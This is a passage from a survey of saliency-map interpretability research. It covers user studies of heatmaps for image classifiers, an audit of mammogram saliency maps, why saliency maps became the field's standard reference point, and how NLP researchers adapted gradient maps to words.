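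Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger study, with 1,150 online participants, in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. It included a husky and wolf task modelled on the original. In each of three rounds, participants studied five examples, then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new photographs without any maps. Some participants saw no maps with the examples. Others saw maps of conspicuous places in the photograph, which are saliency maps in the older sense and take no account of the classifier.

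The second task was to predict how a network would classify leaves from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape. The third used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, two species that a standard ImageNet network often confuses. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions in the last round:

| Shown with the examples | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
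| Map made without the classifier | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |
| Occlusion | 78.1 | 82.9 | 55.1 |

The husky result therefore holds with proper controls. Over the three rounds, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad all helped significantly, while the maps made without the classifier did not. The gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped with the leaves, but no method helped with the foxes.

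Colin and colleagues think the reason is that a map shows where a classifier's evidence is in the image but not what that evidence is. The location is enough to show that a classifier uses the background instead of the animal, but not to explain how it tells apart two similar kinds of fox. In support of this, they found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from three tasks.

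They also found that methods that scored well on the deletion test were no more useful to people, and some of the least useful methods had among the best scores. A map can accurately show which pixels matter and still be too hard for people to learn from.

### Deciding whether an answer is right

A doctor or a content moderator usually needs to decide whether to accept a classifier's answer, rather than predict what it will be. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 members of the public photographs with a network's label and its confidence in that label, and asked whether each label was right. Some participants also saw one kind of heatmap, while others saw the three most similar training photographs from the predicted class. The network was wrong about two thirds of the photographs, and half of those errors occurred because the researchers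 had altered the images to fool it.

| Shown with the label and confidence | Correct decisions, ImageNet | Correct decisions, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbations | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most prominent object, made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the heatmaps made no clear difference, and people did best with similar photographs. On dog breeds, both extremal perturbations and similar photographs made people significantly worse at the task. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that heatmaps often marked a broad part of the dog's body rather than a distinguishing feature.

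The results look better for maps if the altered images are left out and the rest are weighted by how common they are in practice. The network alone, with a cut-off for accepting its labels, then made 80.8% of the ImageNet decisions correctly. People who saw its confidence reached 84.8%, and those who also saw heatmaps reached up to 88.8%. But people who saw the map of the most prominent object, which contained no information about the network, improved too. Some of the benefit may therefore come from directing people's attention to the object rather than from explaining the network's answer.

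Machine learning researchers also did worse with saliency maps in a small follow-up. Of the 11 participants, the five who used Grad-CAM made 68.0% of their decisions correctly, compared with 76.7% for the six who used similar photographs.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested Grad-CAM and three other kinds of explanation in 19 studies with 950 participants. The studies used bird species and hid their names so that participants had to rely on the explanations. Participants who saw one prediction with its Grad-CAM map believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. The researchers attribute this misplaced belief to confirmation bias. However, no group judged predictions without explanations, so the study cannot show how much of the belief came from the maps.

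In the main task, participants saw Grad-CAM maps for four possible bird species and chose the one they thought was correct. They were right 71.2% of the time when the network had been right, but only 26.4% of the time when it had been wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. They were better at identifying which species the network had chosen, with 53.6% correct even when its choice was wrong. One would expect this from fairly faithful maps, because they carry information about the network's preference, and viewers who treat that as evidence about the bird will repeat the network's mistakes.

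Participants in Kim and colleagues' studies still wanted explanations. On average, they would give up a model with explanations for one without only if the second model was 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones.

Both groups also checked whether maps that located the object well led to better decisions. Nguyen and colleagues found correlations of at most 0.22, and Kim and colleagues found no meaningful relationship. A good score in the pointing game is therefore a poor guide to whether a map will help people decide better.

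### Deciding whether a model is fit for use

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to judge whole models. The participants acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with a model's predictions and saliency maps, then rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. Some models were sound, while others had a deliberate fault, such as wrong labels in the training data, a randomised top layer or reliance on the background.

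Participants firmly rejected the models with wrong training labels or a randomised layer, but mainly because the predictions were visibly wrong, and they seldom gave the maps as their reason. The model that relied on the background was a better test of the maps, because its flaw was harder to see from its predictions. Its median rating was 2 with gradient maps and with SmoothGrad, compared with 4 for a sound model. With integrated gradients, both models had a median rating of 3. Most participants said the maps had not highlighted what they expected, yet some still recommended the model.

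The maps did contain the evidence. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a network on birds pasted onto sky and dogs pasted onto a bamboo forest. It learned the backgrounds so well that it could label empty scenes with 97% accuracy, and the saliency maps highlighted the backgrounds. People had difficulty going from seeing a strange map to rejecting the model.

### Why unsuspected flaws are harder to find

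The husky experiment and the horse tag suggest that saliency maps expose a classifier's flaws, but several controlled studies suggest that people seldom find those flaws by using the maps. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tried to explain this conflict in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They suspected that the maps' usefulness depended on whether the user already knew what to look for.

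Researchers trained networks to estimate children's ages from hand X-rays, and added a false cue to the images of the youngest group. The cue was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as flawed if adding the cue to other children's X-rays made it place them in the youngest group more than 85% of the time.

When an X-ray contained the tag, the flawed network's maps highlighted it. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, their structural similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag ranged from 0.65 for the gradient to 0.81 for guided backpropagation. But when the researchers put the tag on X-rays for a sound network that did not use it, the similarity of that network's maps to the same ideal map was still 0.46 to 0.61. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to test the network, for example by removing the tag, but it does not prove that the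 network relies on the tag. The maps were unreliable for the blurred background even when the researchers knew about it.

A more basic problem is that a saliency map can highlight only what is in the image. Maps of X-rays without a tag therefore can't show an engineer how strongly the network would react to one. To find the flaw, the engineer has to think of the tag, find or make an image that contains it, and compute the map for the class the network associates with it.

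Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate classifiers of dog breeds on the same scale from 1 to 5. They told one group about possible false cues and left the other group uninformed. Besides SmoothGrad, they tested a list of influential training images and TCAV, which measures how much a class score depends on a concept chosen by the user, such as stripes. These are the median ratings of the flawed model:

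| Shown with the predictions | Not told about false cues | Told about false cues |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

The maps made people more cautious, lowering the median rating from 4 to 3, but a 3 is not a rejection. Telling SmoothGrad users about false cues made no difference. Only the group given TCAV, which measures how much a model relies on a specific suspected cue, rejected the model. Knowing what to look for is therefore often necessary but not always enough.

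The husky task was easier because snow covered a large area, appeared in the photographs people examined, and is obviously not part of a wolf. Participants in Colin and colleagues' version could therefore work out the rule without a hint. A blurred background or a subtle difference between foxes lacks at least one of these advantages.

Even Lapuschkin and colleagues, who found the horse tag, missed another flaw when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye. Their neural network accepted only square images, so they had padded the photographs at the borders. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a cue. They discovered this only after a program sorted the maps into groups by similarity, which showed that the network recognised aeroplanes in several distinct ways. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

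The padding had been visible in the maps all along, so a program may be able to detect a flaw that people overlook. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a method for scoring how well explanations can be used to detect unknown false cues, and argues that some may be effective. The score does not measure whether a busy engineer would notice those cues in the explanation.

### User studies from 2025 and 2026

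Recent studies often give people an easier task than finding a fault. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 participants looked at heatmaps of photographs with at least two objects and said which object the model was focusing on. The first Grad-CAM study had used a similar task ten years earlier. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 participants tried to name an object from its highlighted parts, then learned the correct class and chose the clearest heatmap. Both tasks favour maps that mark the object, whether or not the classifier depends on it.

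Other studies collect people's opinions of the maps. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) had 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rate whether gradient maps gave enough information and made them trust the classification. A higher trust rating is not necessarily good, since Kim and colleagues found that people believed most wrong predictions. In *LLEXICORP* (2025), which combines saliency maps with written descriptions of concepts, only 61% of responses agreed with the areas highlighted for a concept, and participants were often unsure whether the maps marked the right place.

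In *SketchXplain* (2026), participants had to recognise a facial expression from a briefly displayed visualisation. The paper notes that this measures how well the visualisation communicates, not whether people can predict what the AI will do.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) is the closest to the earlier experiments. Participants learned to predict a simulated AI's answers from heatmaps laid over line graphs. The researchers had decided in advance which part of each graph determined the answer, so they could control how much of the heatmap was correct, from 100% down to 55%. This let them separate the effect of a map's accuracy from that of its appearance, which is hard to do with a real network.

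None of these tasks requires people to find a fault they haven't been told about, so the findings do not overturn the results from 2020 to 2022.

### When a map misses the tumour

In medicine, a map that highlights the diseased area can reassure a doctor that the classifier has used the right evidence. This is worth checking because classifiers can use the wrong evidence. Adebayo and colleagues cite a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner used for the X-ray. A faithful map of such a network would not necessarily be brightest over the fracture.

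*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) audited saliency maps for mammograms. Dense breast tissue can hide tumours on a mammogram because it looks white, as many tumours do. The audit covered 1,345 images of breasts with cancer, three kinds of convolutional network, and maps from Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion. A map counted as a hit if its brightest point fell within 5 millimetres of the area a radiologist had outlined.

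Grad-CAM hit 58% of the cancers in non-dense breasts but 44% in dense ones, and the other two methods showed similar gaps. A random point would have hit slightly more often in dense breasts, so a difference in the chance hit rate does not explain the gap.

The audit's main measure compares the brightness of the map inside and outside the outlined area, or lesion:

lift = log₂ (average brightness in the lesion / average brightness in the rest of the breast)

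A map that is equally bright everywhere has a lift of 0, and each additional point doubles the lesion's brightness relative to its surroundings. Grad-CAM's lift was 0.86 points lower in dense breasts, so this relative brightness was about 45% lower.

Patients with dense breasts therefore got worse maps, but density was not the only difference between the groups. In dense breasts, 58.7% of the lesions were calcifications (clusters of tiny calcium specks), compared with 31.8% in the others, and maps were much worse at marking calcifications than solid lumps. After adjusting for such differences, Jaheen found these gaps in lift:

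| Method | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −0.86 | −0.15 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.62 | +0.10 |
| Occlusion | −1.27 | −0.56 |

Only the gap for occlusion remained statistically significant. It came mostly from one of the three networks, and it too lost significance when the adjustment could differ between methods. Adjusting for cancer type may also remove part of the effect of density, if dense tissue affects which kinds of cancer doctors find.

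Three controls help to separate the possible causes:

- **The image.** A simple filter that marks small bright spots, without any classifier, also did worse in dense breasts, by 0.44. The lesions there stand out less. The unadjusted gaps for all three saliency methods were larger than this, although only the difference for occlusion survived a correction for the number of tests.
- **The learned weights.** Maps from networks with random weights showed no gap between dense and non-dense breasts. The gap therefore depends on something the networks had learned.
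- **Reliance on the lesion.** The audit filled in the lesion with surrounding tissue and measured how far the cancer score fell, compared with filling in areas of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. The fall was smaller in dense breasts, so the networks relied less on the lesions there.

The last control shows how a map can miss a tumour and still accurately reflect what the network used. If filling in the tumour barely changes the score, the network was using something else, and a map that highlighted the tumour would be misleading. The networks were less accurate in dense breasts, where they ranked a malignant image above a benign one 75.5% of the time, compared with 82.0% in non-dense breasts.

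Jaheen also tested faithfulness directly, using ROAD's method of filling in removed pixels. In 94% to 99% of the images, removing the brightest parts of the map first lowered the score more than removing the darkest parts first. The maps therefore carried information about the networks, even though more than half of Grad-CAM's peaks missed the cancer in dense breasts.

The audit used scans of old film mammograms, all containing a lesion that a radiologist had already found, and no radiologist used the maps to make decisions. It therefore cannot show how the maps would affect diagnosis in a screening clinic. For a doctor looking at a single mammogram, a highlight away from the tumour could mean that either the map or the classifier is wrong. Filling in the tumour and running the classifier again would help to tell which.

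## Why did vision's saliency maps become the standard reference point?

Saliency maps did badly in many of these tests and user studies, but researchers kept using them and writing about them. A method can be a reference point as a commonly used tool, as the baseline a new method has to beat, or as an example for critics. Bad results may discourage people from using a method, but they also make it a better example for critics.

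### Tool, baseline and target

In medical imaging, people usually use Grad-CAM. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging* both rank it first. It also ranks first in the brain-imaging counts that *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) takes from two broader surveys of medical image analysis. The order changes in fields where the input is often not an image. SHAP ranks first in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025). *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 language specialists, all of whom used perturbation methods.

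| Field | What the source counts | Most used | Another method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dental images | 76 uses of a method | Grad-CAM, 36 | Attention maps, 9 |
| 3D medical scans | 32 studies | CAM and Grad-CAM family, 21 | Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), 5 |
| Healthcare systems tested with users | Studies using each method | SHAP, 17 | Grad-CAM, 7 |
| Language processing | 15 specialists | Perturbation methods such as SHAP and LIME, 15 | Gradient methods, 6 |

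Most of these counts come from medicine, and they measure use rather than users' satisfaction. Only four of the 15 language specialists thought their methods met their goals.

Some of this use looks like habit. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers, which lack the feature maps the method was designed for. Of these papers, 101 cited only methods built for convolutional networks, and another 13 cited no method. Only 26 justified the choice or cited a version for transformers that they had used.

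The missing details matter because Grad-CAM can be applied to a transformer in many ways. Wall and colleagues count well over 100 plausible versions for one standard network, depending on the layer, the values taken from it and how those values are weighted. They tried many of these on a photograph of a terrier. Some maps highlighted the dog, others highlighted its surroundings, and a few looked almost like negatives of the maps that highlighted the dog. An author could pick the most convincing map without readers knowing.

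Eshghi and colleagues call gradient-based methods the reference point for most research on class activation maps, the group of methods that includes Grad-CAM. In the wider field, some researchers go further and test a new method by checking how closely its explanations agree with those of an established method, as if the older explanations were correct. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) describe this practice in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* and object that such agreement shows only that an explanation meets expectations. Grad-CAM's results support their objection, since its maps only weakly matched the effect of covering patches of the image.

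Saliency maps became a target of criticism. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, cite seven papers from 2016 to 2020 as signs of growing scepticism about saliency methods. They add that Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his approach from those methods.

All this shows what researchers did, but not why. The evidence for the causes comes from timing, comparisons between fields, and researchers' own accounts of their choices.

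### Vision was the default subject

Saphra (2021) argues in *Against Monodomainism* that machine learning treated computer vision as its normal subject and language as a special case. Linguists call the plain form of a word "unmarked" and a form with an added ending or prefix "marked". Saphra writes that, in the same way, people who studied image classifiers said they worked in "machine learning", while those who studied language models had to add "and natural language processing".

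To support this, Saphra used Google Scholar to search papers from ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and COLT, which specialises in learning theory. Saphra searched for references to CVPR, a major vision conference, and to the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main language conferences, then ran another pair of searches for small standard datasets.

| Papers searched | Vision | Language |
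|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020, conferences | 541 (CVPR) | 169 (ACL and its sister conferences) |
| COLT since 2017, conferences | 23 (CVPR) | 13 (ACL and its sister conferences) |
| ICML 2020, datasets | 264 (MNIST, handwritten digits) | 16 (WikiText or Penn Treebank) |

If anything, the first comparison favors language, because it sets several language conferences against a single vision conference. But a text search counts any mention, whatever the paper is about. CVPR published the ImageNet dataset and the ResNet architecture, so a paper about faster training that used either would add to vision's total. Such use fits Saphra's argument that vision was the default place to try things out, but it doesn't mean that 541 papers were about vision. MNIST is also popular because it is small and quick to use. At COLT, the gap is only ten papers over several years.

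The searches also provide no evidence about interpretability, and by 2020, seven years after the first gradient maps of ImageNet photographs, saliency maps were already established in the field.

Saphra and Wiegreffe write that in 2020 machine learning mostly meant image classification and interpretability mostly meant saliency. Their evidence for the first claim is Saphra's own count, so the two sources aren't independent. For the second, they cite six well-known papers as examples of gradient-based saliency, although one of them introduced LIME, which doesn't use gradients.

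Nauta and colleagues classified 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at one of twelve large conferences between 2014 and 2020. Three quarters of the papers explained neural networks, and 63% dealt with classification. The most common kind of explanation was a list of importance scores (27%), followed by heatmaps and then explanations that simply mark features as relevant or not. Most of the heatmaps were for images.

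The claim that interpretability mostly meant saliency is fair if "saliency" covers every method that scores features by importance, but exaggerated if it means only heatmaps of photographs. Vision's central place in machine learning is well documented, but its effect on interpretability is an inference. Researchers with new ideas probably tried them on ImageNet photographs, where saliency maps were already the standard comparison.

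### How much did low cost matter?

Ali Abdalla compares how long two simple methods take in The Gradient's *A Visual History of Interpretation for Image Recognition*. Covering each of 100 regions of a photograph in turn takes about 100 times as long as classifying it once. A gradient map needs a single backward pass and no labels beyond those used to train the classifier. Eshghi and colleagues also say gradient methods are attractive partly because they take little computation, so there is at least some testimony that this helped make saliency maps the standard.

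Needing little compute helps explain why so many people tried gradient methods, but not why they settled on Grad-CAM. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation take about as much compute as Grad-CAM, yet in the review of 3D scans, only four of the 32 studies used integrated gradients or ordinary gradient maps, while 21 used the Grad-CAM family. The language specialists favored methods that need more compute. All 15 used perturbation methods, which run the model many times for each explanation, and only six used gradients.

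### A heatmap that nobody can read

Anyone can see when a heatmap on a photograph covers a dog. The same mathematics applies to speech, but the resulting heatmap is much harder to read.

*Introspection for convolutional automatic speech recognition* (Krug and Stober, 2018) deliberately used a speech recogniser that resembled an image classifier. Its input was a spectrogram, a picture of sound with time along one axis and frequency along the other. The convolutional network used 206 time steps and 128 frequency bands to predict each letter. Krug and Stober then made gradient maps and LRP maps for the predicted letters.

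Krug and Stober expected the maps for "a" to highlight formants, the bands of strong frequencies that characterise a vowel. In one example, the gradient map marked a single moment across all frequencies, and LRP marked two small spots. Maps for different recordings of the same letter rarely shared a pattern. Krug and Stober accepted that the highlighted places might matter to the network, but they couldn't recognise an "a" in them.

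The maps still contained useful information. Krug and Stober took a peak in each map as the moment when the letter occurred, lined up all the spectrograms for that letter and averaged them. They then subtracted the average for all letters. With this alignment, "a" showed two formants, at about 700 and 2,700 hertz. When they used the gradient maps for the alignment, "t" showed a short burst across all frequencies, as a phonetician would expect. Without alignment, no letter had a visible pattern.

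The experiment covers one network, and Krug and Stober judged the patterns by eye. They also had to adapt LRP to the network, and their version no longer conserved total relevance, which may partly explain its poor results. They left out Grad-CAM because on this network it would have shown which times mattered, but not which frequencies.

Krug and Stober say that researchers concentrate on images because people find it easy to judge the results. They repeated the point about speech in *Gradient-Adjusted Neuron Activation Profiles for Comprehensive Introspection of Convolutional Speech Recognition Models* (2020). Ease of judgment is therefore one of the better-documented causes, since the people reporting it had trouble applying the methods outside vision.

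Vision's head start after 2012 and its default status in machine learning are more likely reasons than legibility for why the standard example came from images and not from text. *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019) discusses the speech experiment and points out that people find short sequences of written words as easy to understand as parts of pictures. A sentence with its important words highlighted could have become the standard example just as well.

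A readable picture also makes a paper easier to publish. Of the 312 papers that Nauta and colleagues studied, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked reasonable. At the more application-oriented conferences, the share was roughly half. The share fell over time, but for years a paper could get into a major conference with no other evidence for its explanations. These figures cover every kind of explanation, so they do not show that heatmaps were worse than the rest.

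### The same photographs, networks and code

By the middle of the 2010s, anyone could download ImageNet photographs and networks already trained on them, so many saliency experiments used the same networks, such as VGG-16, ResNet-50 and Inception. Researchers could compare a new method with several older ones without training anything, and readers could compare the pictures with those in earlier papers.

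Software libraries also made saliency methods easier to use. iNNvestigate, released in 2018, offered guided backpropagation, integrated gradients, LRP and several other methods through one interface. Facebook released Captum, a similar library for its PyTorch software, in 2019. These libraries may explain why old methods stayed in use, since a method that takes one line of code is a convenient baseline whatever its faults. They can't explain the maps' rise, because they appeared five or six years after the first ImageNet gradient maps.

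The audit of vision transformers offers some evidence of this. Of its 175 papers, 17 cited only a code library, pytorch-grad-cam, as the source for the method. The library includes a version for transformers but no argument that the method suits them. That version takes its values from an early step in a transformer layer, before self-attention mixes information between patches, and many published studies use the same step. Wall and colleagues do not show that these studies copied the library, but with so many versions possible, a shared default is a likely reason they use the same step.

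### Who was asking for explanations?

Governments also wanted explanations. In 2016, DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced its Explainable AI programme, which funded research until 2021. The European Union adopted its data protection law, the GDPR, the same year. The law took effect in 2018 and entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions.

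Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in 2016 that the law would create a "right to explanation". Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that it did not, because it explicitly mentions explaining a decision only in a recital, a non-binding part of the preamble. Despite this dispute, machine-learning researchers used the law to motivate their work. Abdalla's article, for example, lists it as one of three reasons for interpreting image classifiers.

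Neither the programme nor the law could have played a larger role at the start, because gradient maps, guided backpropagation, LRP and CAM all appeared before both.

Outside demand may still have increased the number of papers. Nauta and colleagues' collection has five papers from 2014 and three from 2015, then grows steadily from 2016, with a large jump in 2018. This growth fits the dates of the programme and the law, but it also fits the spread of deep learning. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in deep learning-based medical image analysis* (2021) links the growing call for explanations to the growing use of deep learning, especially where the stakes are high. Nauta and colleagues also note that terms such as "explainable AI" may not yet have been in use in 2014 and 2015, so their search may have missed some early work.

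The clearest link between the demand for explanations and images is in medicine. Neither DARPA nor the GDPR called for heatmaps, and a decision such as a loan refusal involves no image to put one on. In *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026) cite a review of more than 900 AI-enabled medical devices cleared for sale in the United States, 76% of them for radiology. They also note that the EU's AI Act of 2024 treats AI for cancer diagnosis as high-risk and requires that users be able to interpret the output. They worry that explanations could become a "checkbox" feature. The studies they reviewed date from 2017 to 2024, before those requirements applied, so the Act did not oblige any of them to include a heatmap.

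### Critics kept the maps in view

Some of the best-known criticism of interpretability research used saliency maps as an example. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton complained that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant. He discussed saliency maps as a way to explain a model after training, and warned that a map describes the model's behavior only near one image and could look very different if a single pixel changed.

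Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim asked for better evidence in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). They proposed three levels of testing. In the most demanding, experts use explanations in their real work. In the next, members of the public do simplified tasks. The least demanding uses a calculation instead of people, such as changing the input to check whether the features marked as important matter. They thought such calculations worked best once studies with people had shown that a type of model was interpretable.

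Researchers tested their methods by calculation more often than with users. Of the 312 papers introducing a method, 58% included a quantitative test but 22% included a user study, and fewer than a quarter of those studies involved experts in the field. Saliency maps are easy to test by calculation, because a program can cover the highlighted pixels and run the classifier again. The demand for rigour therefore led to a lot of research for which saliency maps were the natural choice.

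Figures from Nauta and colleagues support this reading. They found 49 papers that applied or evaluated explanation methods without introducing one, and the number rose sharply in 2019 and 2020. Of these, 82% dealt with explanations of single predictions, compared with 64% of the papers that introduced methods. Nauta and colleagues suggest that such explanations may be easier to apply and compare. The figures don't prove the argument, because saliency maps are only one kind of single-prediction explanation.

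Cynthia Rudin went further in 2019, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin argued, as Jacovi and Goldberg later did, that an explanation simpler than the model must sometimes be wrong, and concluded that important decisions should come from models people can follow directly. One example was an image of a husky whose saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look much the same.

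Lipton had already pointed out a problem with this remedy: even a simple kind of model stops being understandable once it grows large enough. In cancer imaging, at least, few researchers have followed Rudin's advice. Of the 371 studies that Fotopoulos and colleagues reviewed, 305 explained a model after training, most often with visualisation. Only 21 used models that were interpretable in themselves, and 45 combined the two.

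It is well documented that critics chose saliency maps as their example, and reasonable to infer that this strengthened the maps' position, because anyone answering the critics had to show results on saliency maps and anyone offering an alternative had to explain how it differed from them.

### Why the rivals spread less

Vision researchers had other ways to study a network. Feature visualisation, which continues the work of Erhan and colleagues, creates images that strongly activate a chosen unit. Network dissection, introduced in 2017, compares each unit's feature map with photographs in which people have outlined objects, textures and other concepts, and names the unit after the best match. TCAV, introduced in 2018, measures how much a class score depends on a concept. Its paper is titled *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, which describes even this alternative in relation to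 saliency methods.

*Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2023) names the 11 explanation methods that recent surveys mention most. All but TCAV can produce a saliency map. In cancer imaging, concepts, prototypes and causal models together account for seven of the 371 studies.

No source documents why the rivals spread less. One plausible reason is that feature visualisation and network dissection describe a network in general, while most researchers wanted to explain a particular answer. Of the papers that introduced methods, 64% explained single predictions and 30% inspected some property of the whole model. Nauta and colleagues are unsure whether this is because people care more about individual decisions or because methods for whole models are harder to develop.

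The other methods also take more preparation than a gradient map, which needs only the photograph and the network. Network dissection needs a large collection of photographs with the concepts outlined. TCAV needs example images of every concept it tests, and the user must already suspect which concept matters.

Feature visualisation doesn't need labels, but its pictures need careful tuning. Krug and Stober adjusted each picture over 250 steps to show what a unit in their speech network responded to. The pictures made sense for the first layers but not for the higher ones. Stronger constraints would have made the pictures more natural, but Krug and Stober warned that such pictures would reflect the data more than the network.

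Saliency maps do not seem to have become the standard because they were more useful. TCAV did better than SmoothGrad, a saliency method, in the 2022 experiment with dog breeds, though only with people who knew about possible false cues. Anyone can make a saliency map without first suspecting a particular false cue.

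## How far did research on language models follow vision?

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) copied gradient maps from vision within months, and later copied the tests for those maps. But many wanted to know what a model had learned about grammar and meaning. A heatmap over one sentence can't show that, so they also developed their own methods.

### Borrowing in the papers' own words

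About six months after Simonyan and colleagues posted their gradient maps, *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network* (Denil, Demiraj and colleagues, 2014) applied the technique to film reviews. Denil and colleagues used a network that classified each review as positive or negative. They treated the opposite of the network's prediction as the correct label, then computed the gradient of the resulting error with respect to each word. The words with the largest gradients counted as the most important, as pixels had in Simonyan and colleagues' maps.

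They also scored whole sentences and used the top few as a summary of the review. In a second paper, *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014) described this as adapting "visualisation techniques from computer vision". They tested the extracted sentences by having a separate classifier label them.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, called their methods "inspired by similar work in computer vision". The paper's title closely resembles Zeiler and Fergus's, and its saliency formula is the linear approximation from 2013, applied to words instead of pixels.

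Aubakirova and Bansal (2016), in *Interpreting Neural Networks to Improve Politeness Comprehension*, likewise credited Simonyan and colleagues. Their network classified requests to Wikipedia editors by politeness. In one request, the gradient map put more weight on "help" than on "please" or "could you". Aubakirova and Bansal also used another technique from vision, which groups inputs by the filters they activate most strongly, and found that some filters responded to words such as "somebody" and others to strings of question marks. They added both cues to an older classifier with hand-written rules and removed some weaker ones. Its accuracy rose from 82.6% to 83.8%, compared with 85.8% for the network. The cues found through the filters were therefore useful, but this result does not test the gradient maps.

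Some of the inventors of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) helped apply it to text. In *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) described the trend towards visualising deep networks as "initiated by the computer vision domain" and asked whether LRP would have the same advantages on text as on images.

The borrowing is less clear in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei, 2015), although the paper came from a vision group and Saphra and Wiegreffe later cited it as an example of borrowed saliency. The networks processed *War and Peace* and the Linux source code one character at a time, and Karpathy and colleagues found memory cells that tracked the length of a line or switched on inside quotation marks. They coloured each character by the cell's activation rather than by a gradient, and the vision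 work they acknowledged as an influence was a study of object detectors' errors.

By 2018, language researchers were crediting vision with the idea of saliency maps. Ghaeini, Fern and Tadepalli (2018), in *Interpreting Recurrent and Attention-Based Neural Models*, wrote that vision had introduced the concept of saliency, although researchers had already made such maps for brain scans in 1995. Koupaee and Wang (2018), in *Analyzing and Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks in NLP*, gave a similar history. They proposed displaying the values of a network's filters instead. To support this method, they showed that it ranked nouns, adjectives and other word classes in almost the same order as gradient maps did. Nauta and colleagues later objected to this kind of validation.

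### From a pixel to a word

A colour pixel has three numbers, and Simonyan and colleagues kept only the largest of its three gradient values. A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, by an embedding, a much longer list of numbers. Li and colleagues used 60 numbers per word and Arras and colleagues used 300. The gradient for each word has as many entries as its embedding, but a heatmap over a sentence needs one value per word. Li and colleagues displayed the absolute value of every entry instead of reducing them to one value, so each word became a row of 60 coloured cells.

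Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, describe two ways to get a single value. One takes the length of the gradient. The other takes the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Suppose a word has the embedding (1, 2) and the gradient of the class score is (0.5, −0.5):

length = √(0.5² + (−0.5)²) ≈ 0.71

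dot product = 1 × 0.5 + 2 × (−0.5) = −0.5

The gradient's length and the dot product measure different things, just as a pixel's weight and its contribution did in the linear classifier with three pixels. The length measures how quickly the score can change if the embedding moves, and by this measure the word matters. The dot product is gradient times input, summed over the embedding. It estimates how much the word contributes compared with an embedding of zeros, and here it is negative, so the word counts against the class. A word with the embedding (2, 2) and the same gradient would also have a gradient length of 0.71, but its dot product would be 0.

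Bastings and Filippova call the size of the gradient "sensitivity" and reserve "saliency" for the gradient multiplied by the input. Earlier papers separated the two less carefully. Denil and colleagues, for example, used the size of the gradient for words and a dot product for sentences in the same system.

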